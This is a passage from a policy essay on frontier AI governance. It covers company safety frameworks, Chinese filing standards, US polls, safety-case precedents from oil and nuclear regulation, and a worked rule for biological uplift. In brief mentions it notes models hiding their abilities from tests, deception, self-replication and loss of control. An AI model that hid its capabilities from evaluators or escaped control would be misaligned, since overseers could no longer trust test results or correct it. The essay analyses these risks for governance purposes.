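Defenders of company frameworks have three main replies, the first of which appeals to developers' knowledge. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that, for some safety tasks, only a frontier developer could take primary responsibility, and that there are few enough of these firms for the law to keep track of them without a huge expansion of the state. This is a good reason to let companies design tests and safeguards, but a poor reason to let them decide how much risk is acceptable. An engineer knows better than the townspeople how likely a dam is to fail, but that doesn't entitle her to decide how much danger they should accept.

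Critics can also publish their objections to company frameworks. Stelling and colleagues graded the companies by name, and journalists and bloggers have attacked particular revisions. A Chinese critic is in a much harder position, since objecting to the political part of the filing test can itself look like the content the test forbids. But criticism can only embarrass a company. Anthropic did not restore its pledge to pause after critics complained loudly about its removal.

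The best reply is that courts and legislatures can overrule a company. California's elected legislature knew that developers wrote their own thresholds and chose to let them continue, but required them to follow what they wrote. A later legislature can withdraw that permission, and voters can replace the legislators. Chinese citizens have no comparable way to replace the leadership of the CAC.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) offers a rubric for grading legitimacy. The lowest grade, "failing", is for arrangements in which private actors make quasi-governmental decisions without democratic authorisation or accountability to the people affected. The next, "strained", is for those in which a democratic body has delegated the decisions to undemocratic ones. By that measure, a purely voluntary framework is failing and one required by SB 53 is strained. The European arrangement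 deserves somewhat more credit, because a public authority can reject a company's judgement about its own risk.

### Industry influence in both systems

The firms that helped write GB/T 45654 also have to pass it. They have little chance of removing the political headings, but they could press for a pass mark that their own filters already meet, or for paperwork that a start-up would struggle to afford. The list of drafters does not show whether they did. If TC260 wrote a test for weapons, the danger would be in the technical details, such as the number of attempts an attacker gets, which regulators are most likely to leave to industry.

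Large Chinese firms can also set standards without a committee. According to Zhu, the state chose 23 leading companies to run open platforms that supply smaller firms with data, software and computing power. It also gave some of them valuable resources, such as public medical data for Tencent and city infrastructure data for Alibaba. Smaller firms that build on a platform come to depend on its owner's technical choices. China revised its Anti-Monopoly Law in 2022 partly to stop dominant firms from abusing technology in this way.

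In the West, companies write the first draft of the rules and then argue over the laws that will enforce them. For example, Anthropic backed SB 53 despite objections from several business groups, and xAI challenged Colorado's AI law.

A company's support for a law does not prove that it has captured the legislature. SB 53 exposed Anthropic to new penalties, and the law's revenue test spares smaller rivals, which a large firm would not ask for if it only wanted to burden them. But legislators who start from company practice may never consider a safeguard that no company has tried, which is a less visible problem than capture.

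### What Americans tell pollsters

Abiri considers power legitimate if the people subject to it widely regard it as rightful. On that view, opinion polls are direct evidence of legitimacy. The most relevant is Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), which asked who should have the final say in a dispute over safety. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) measured confidence in government and companies separately. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) offered people a wider choice of institutions.

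| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | 1,690 US adults, June 2026 | Who should generally have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree over safety? | Government 49%, companies 16%, not sure 35% |
| Verasight | The same | Whom do the industry's own proposed regulations mainly serve? | Companies 43%, the public 9%, both equally 15%, not sure 33% |
| Pew Research Center | US adults, February 2026 | How much confidence do you have in the government to regulate AI effectively, and in companies to develop and use it responsibly? | Little or none: government 67%, companies 59% |
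| Sargent and colleagues | 2,000 US adults, March and April 2025 | Whom would you trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI? | "None of the above" was the commonest answer; most who chose an institution chose a partnership |

Americans clearly prefer the government to the companies as the judge of a dispute, and Verasight found almost no difference between Democrats (53%) and Republicans (52%). Americans also expect the government to do the job badly. These views are compatible, since someone can believe that elected officials should make a decision and still have a low opinion of those in office.

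The public seems most sure that whoever makes the decisions should be subject to checks. In the Verasight poll, 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before release, and 80% would let the federal government block a system found to pose a risk.

The wording and source of each survey matter. Verasight's answer option about rules that serve the companies included the explanation that firms shape regulation in their own favour, which may have suggested the idea to some respondents. Sargent and colleagues asked who should run AI systems, not who should write rules for them. In AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), voters preferred required government review of the most capable models by nearly three to one, but AIPI is an advocacy group. Anthropic has less reason to exaggerate distrust of its own industry, and in its June 2026 survey only 15% of Americans trusted AI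 companies to decide how AI is developed and used.

Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* reports that 78% of respondents feel they have little or no say in how companies and government develop and regulate AI. So citizens can judge that even their own democratic state does poorly on the input test.

### Can an undemocratic author write a good rule?

By Schmidt's reasoning, the protection that some rules provide could make up for the public's lack of say in writing them. A pandemic would endanger Chinese officials along with everyone else, and Sheehan and Singer observe that an AI beyond human control would also be beyond the Party's control. Company executives face the same risks. A ban on helping strangers make nerve agents needs good chemistry and testing far more than it needs a vote, and its text would be no worse for having come from TC260 or OpenAI.

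People can't wait for results to learn whether a rule protects them from catastrophe. If a bad rule leaves a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, the chance of ten years without one is still about 90% (0.99¹⁰), so the rule would probably look like a success for a decade. Food safety officials can count poisonings and correct a standard that fails, but a rule meant to prevent catastrophe has to be judged before one happens. To do that, people need to see the evidence and be free to say that it is weak. A government or company that punishes criticism of its rules, or keeps the evidence private, loses the best chance of finding a mistake.

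Expertise also cannot settle some questions, such as how much risk a country should run for faster medical research, or whether a government that can shut down any dangerous model should be able to shut down one that criticises it. A democratic legislature can get these wrong too, but it has to defend its decisions to people who bear the consequences. A company is accountable mainly to its owners, and the CAC is accountable mainly to the Party.

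Chinese authorship is therefore not a good reason to reject a standard on weapons, but anyone deciding whether to accept one should first check what else the same powers allow. A narrow rule with a published test for a named danger requires less trust in its author than a broad power to keep AI "safe".

### People in other countries

Scharpf wrote about the related problem that a decision can be fully democratic for the people inside a border yet imposed on everyone outside it. For example, when the German central bank raised interest rates, French workers could lose their jobs, although they had no vote in Germany.

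Frontier AI has the same problem on a larger scale. A Kenyan has no vote in California and no part in TC260's work. The committee's working group on AI security includes the Chinese arms of some foreign companies, but they represent businesses, not foreign publics. Governments can regulate the products that reach their own markets, and the European Union's market is large enough that companies listen. A small country has much less leverage, and no country can use market rules to stop a foreign training run.

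Harm thresholds set in dollars can also overlook foreigners' interests. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* points out that damage a rich country could afford may be catastrophic for a poorer one. Many countries produce less than $100 billion a year, so an attack could ruin one of their economies without reaching the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

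Moving the decision to an international body would give more people a voice, but it would be difficult. Scharpf explains that people accept being outvoted when they feel they belong to the same community as the majority, and most of the world's people don't feel they share a community. If every government must agree instead, any one of them can block the rule. Agreement should be easier on weapons and loss of control than on political speech, because hardly any government wants either danger, while many want to control speech. Some Americans might welcome an international body. In the survey by Sargent and colleagues, people who considered monitoring advanced AI more important were more likely to prefer a multinational partnership.

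## Combining state mandates with company frameworks

A state could require developers to write their own safety rules and could reject rules that are too weak. The criminologist John Braithwaite described this arrangement in *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982), an article about corporate crime. A government agency would approve each company's rules for its own operations or send them back, and anyone who broke an approved rule would break the law. The company would pay for its own inspectors, whose head would have to tell the agency whenever management overruled them.

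Braithwaite expected such rules to fit each company better and change faster than general ones. But he also expected that companies would try to write rules that defeated the purpose of the law, that their inspectors would never be fully independent, and that the agency would have many rules to read. The last problem is smaller for frontier AI, which has few developers.

California and the European Union already have parts of this arrangement. California punishes a large developer for breaking its own framework, but no official has to approve the framework. The EU's AI Office can challenge a framework, but a developer does not need the office's approval before launching a model.

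### When it worked for oil and nuclear power

In July 1988, explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. The operator had a written permit system to stop staff from starting equipment that was under repair, but workers often did not follow it. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, also found the government's inspections superficial. On his recommendation, Britain began requiring every offshore operator to write a safety case and have the regulator accept it before running a platform. The government also took safety regulation away from its energy department, which had been promoting oil production at the same time.

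Government approval of a company's plan can fail, as it did in the United States. Before the Deepwater Horizon disaster killed 11 workers in 2010, federal officials had approved a BP oil spill plan that listed walruses among the wildlife of the Gulf of Mexico and named an expert who had died years earlier. The agency that approved the plan was short of technical staff and collected revenue from the drilling it regulated.

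A regulator needs to understand a company's safety plan, be free to refuse it and have no stake in production. Britain has not had a platform disaster as deadly as Piper Alpha since 1988, but such disasters were rare before then too, so this is weak evidence that safety cases work. AI developers also have only a few years of incidents to learn from, while oil engineers had decades of accidents.

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators added self-policing to federal regulation by setting up an institute to inspect one another's plants. Joseph Rees argued in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that this worked partly because an accident at one plant threatened the whole industry, and partly because a federal regulator could step in. AI companies also share the blame for each other's accidents. But most electricity companies had local monopolies at the time, while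 OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers and so have more reason to hide things from each other.

### How China could require company policies

Zhang and colleagues propose that China require company safety policies and tests for dangerous capabilities. Their starting point is the country's Emergency Response Law, which has four phases of prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. The national emergency plan of February 2025 already lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases.

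Zhang and colleagues put company policies in the prevention phase because a developer would choose its safeguards before it needed them. They compare these policies to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. Capability tests belong to the monitoring phase because they give early warning, as seismic monitoring does for earthquakes. TC260's emergency guide already follows the same four phases, but it does not explicitly address frontier risks.

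| Part of the proposal | Chinese instrument | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| A policy with several thresholds above the current model's level and safeguards for each | The documents that providers keep under GB/T 45654 | Who sets the thresholds? |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | The assessment under GB/T 45654, or a new TC260 standard | Who runs the tests, and which result is a failure? |
| No launch without a policy and a passed test | Filing with the CAC | How would officials judge a policy? |
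| A firmer legal basis for all of this | A future AI law | When would it come, and what would it require? |

The authors deliberately leave open whether China should let developers set their own thresholds, as California does, or require particular safeguards at thresholds set by the state. This choice matters more than anything else in the proposal because if the CAC checked only that a policy existed, a developer could file a vague one and carry on as before. The authors also propose no penalty for a company that breaks its policy after the CAC has accepted its filing.

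Filing is convenient because it already exists, and Article 4 of the Interim Measures gives a weapons test some legal basis. But Zhang and colleagues want to reduce risk throughout research and development, and a company files only when it wants to serve the public. A statute could apply earlier. The model AI law they cite, by scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, would require risk assessments before and during deployment, but these still might not cover a model that stays inside the company.

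Zhang and colleagues accept that their design could combine the faults of both systems, with rigid state requirements and underreporting by companies. They add that safety policies work best for dangers that people can foresee and measure. The oil industry's experience suggests that China would also need to separate the officials who judge a model from those who promote the AI industry. According to an article that Zhang and colleagues cite from the *Columbia Journal of Transnational Law*, the Chinese government is at once policymaker, investor, supplier, customer and regulator of AI. Britain removed a conflict of this kind after Piper Alpha.

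### Shanghai's yellow and red lines

China already has a detailed template for such policies in the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, the voluntary text from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. Its yellow lines come from the paper *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), which presents them as an extension of company policies like Anthropic's. A model needs only basic testing until it crosses a yellow line, after which it needs stricter safeguards.

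The lines divide models into three zones. A developer can release a green model with standard measures, but a yellow one needs stronger safeguards and authorisation. Crossing a red line can stop development or release. The second version, from July 2026, sets red lines for cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, large-scale manipulation and loss of control.

The laboratory has tested models against these lines. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers seven areas of risk and reports that no model crossed a red line. No model crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research, but most were in the yellow zone for persuasion. The testers could not rule out that most models were also in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks.

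That uncertain result needed a follow-up, but Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) left out biology and chemistry when they updated the report in February. The update covered cyberattacks, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. The 2025 results are also too old to reassure anyone about current models. By August 2026, according to a headline in AI Safety in China, the risk indices on Concordia's separate monitoring platform had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold.

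No leading Chinese developer appears to have adopted the framework as its own policy. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* treats it as the laboratory's own risk management strategy, and notes that DeepSeek was missing from the second round of Chinese safety commitments in 2025. Z.ai has come closest. In November 2026, staff at Z.ai and Concordia published a companion framework for models with downloadable weights, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It advises developers in general, so it does not bind Z.ai.

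The companion is still useful because many of the original safeguards for yellow models, such as checking users' identities and filtering their requests, stop working once anyone can download the weights. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to judge an open model by what a well-resourced attacker could make it do after further training. An ability that is tolerable behind an API may be too dangerous in an open release. For yellow models they recommend staged or restricted access, citing Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which security partners tested before the company published the weights.

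A regulator would struggle to enforce this framework as written. Tse and colleagues want developers to set thresholds by a "holistic judgment" of the model's abilities, its possible users, its surroundings and society's resilience. The same model could be acceptable in one country and too dangerous in another, although its weights would soon reach both. They also recommend lighter checks for models well below the closed frontier, which saves effort but means that every advance by a closed model would loosen the checks on open ones. They do warn that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases.

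Some of these ideas may still reach state standards through Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, who chairs a TC260 working group. At the group's first meeting, on 31 March 2026, he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for work towards international recognition of test results, according to AI Safety in China. TC260's priorities for the year, published a few days later, included agent safety and guardrails.

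### What Western governments could borrow

Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that some people in China think the United States should strengthen its own AI rules if it is so worried about frontier risk. They have a point, and the United States could take some ideas for doing so from the filing system.

Western governments could start with a common test. OpenAI and Anthropic measure biological risk differently, so outsiders cannot easily tell whose model is more dangerous. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (June 2026) described industry-wide confusion over how to measure AI risk. A shared test would make results comparable and stop a company from choosing the measure that makes its model look safest. Companies should also keep running their own tests, because if every developer relied on the shared one, they could all miss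 the same danger. Western governments should not copy the Chinese practice of letting a developer write its own question bank.

Requiring approval before launch is a bigger step. The Trump administration has already moved towards this informally by debating how Anthropic should release Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios. A published procedure would be fairer than private bargaining, in which a well-connected company may get a better deal. Requiring approval also puts the burden of proof on the developer while a release can still be stopped, which matters most for open-weight models.

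If companies needed government approval to release a model, security teams might wait months for one that could help them find flaws, while criminals used a foreign one. An agency without enough experts would either delay everything or approve whatever it received. A government could also block a chatbot because it disliked the chatbot's politics and cite safety as the reason. A law could limit that power by naming the dangers that justify a refusal, setting a deadline for decisions and letting the company appeal to a court.

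Fixed minimum values would stop companies from competing to promise less. For example, a law could require safeguards to withstand 200 hours of expert attacks, whereas GPT-5.5's safeguards lasted six hours in a test before its release. The 200-hour minimum would be somewhat arbitrary, and some developers would aim only to meet it, but it would still be a firmer requirement than "appropriate measures". Minimums suit safeguards that testers know how to measure. They would do little for loss of control, because no test for it is yet good enough to write into law.

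### One rule for biological weapons

Biological weapons are a good subject for a combined rule, because governments and companies both want to prevent them and developers already test their models for this danger. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites an international group of experts who warn that frontier models are lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse. It is hard to decide how much help from a model is too much. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) criticizes phrases like "meaningful uplift" for lacking the numbers that consistent enforcement needs.

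The state could set a numerical threshold for danger. For example, a regulator could decide that a model is dangerous if it raises novices' success rate by at least 10 percentage points on harmless laboratory tasks that require skills similar to those needed for harmful ones. The rule would apply to a model unless the evidence ruled out an increase that large.

The start-up from the earlier examples now wants to release Beacon, its stronger model. Testers give 100 novices ordinary internet access, and 20 of them succeed. Another 100 get the same access plus a version of Beacon without its refusals, and 24 succeed. The measured increase is 4 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −7.5 to 15.5 points. Because the trial cannot exclude a 10-point increase, Beacon needs the safeguards.

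With 500 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from about −1 to 9 points, and Beacon would be exempt. Therefore, a developer could not escape the rule by running a trial too small to detect an effect. Trials of this size are slow and expensive, so the regulator could exempt models that score far below experts on a secret written test. A developer could also skip the trial by accepting the safeguards.

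The start-up writes its own plan for those safeguards, including security for the weights during training. It proposes filters and account checks for its public chatbot. If the testers fail to get dangerous instructions out of the chatbot in 200 hours, the regulator approves it.

The regulator would probably refuse permission to publish Beacon's weights, because the filters and account checks would not come with them. Safety training would not help much. Tse and colleagues report that researchers reversed the effects of some advanced methods for removing dangerous knowledge by retraining a model on as few as ten unrelated examples. The start-up could train a new model without the hazardous material and ask the testers to attack that one. This safeguard seems to last better, but a user could still give the model the missing information in a prompt.

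| Job | Who does it | How an old weakness could return |
|---|---|---|
| Set the threshold | The legislature names the danger; the regulator sets the number and reviews it every year | Officials let the number go out of date or drop the danger, as TC260 did when it turned its 2024 document into a national standard |
| Write the safeguards | The developer | The developer promises only what it must |
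| Test the model and its safeguards | A laboratory that the regulator chooses and a levy on all developers funds | The model hides its ability, or the test becomes too easy |
| Decide on release | The regulator, within 60 days and with published reasons | Officials delay, decide in secret or refuse for political reasons |
| Check compliance | The developer's compliance chief, who must report being overruled, and inspectors from a separate agency | The developer controls what the inspectors see |

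These weaknesses would be more likely in some countries than in others. In China, the CAC could run the tests well and still hide its reasons, and a developer would be unwise to take it to court. An American agency would have to publish more, but it might depend on the companies for expertise and hire people who hoped to work for them later. It could end up approving frameworks with obvious errors, as US regulators did when they approved a BP oil spill plan for the Gulf of Mexico that listed walruses among the local wildlife.

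The law also needs a rule for when the regulator misses the 60-day deadline. Officials could block a product by doing nothing if a missed deadline always meant refusal, and an understaffed office would let everything through if it always meant approval. Instead, the law could allow a chatbot whose safeguards had passed the test to be released to the public after 60 days, because the regulator can still order its withdrawal. The weights would stay private until an official had approved their release.
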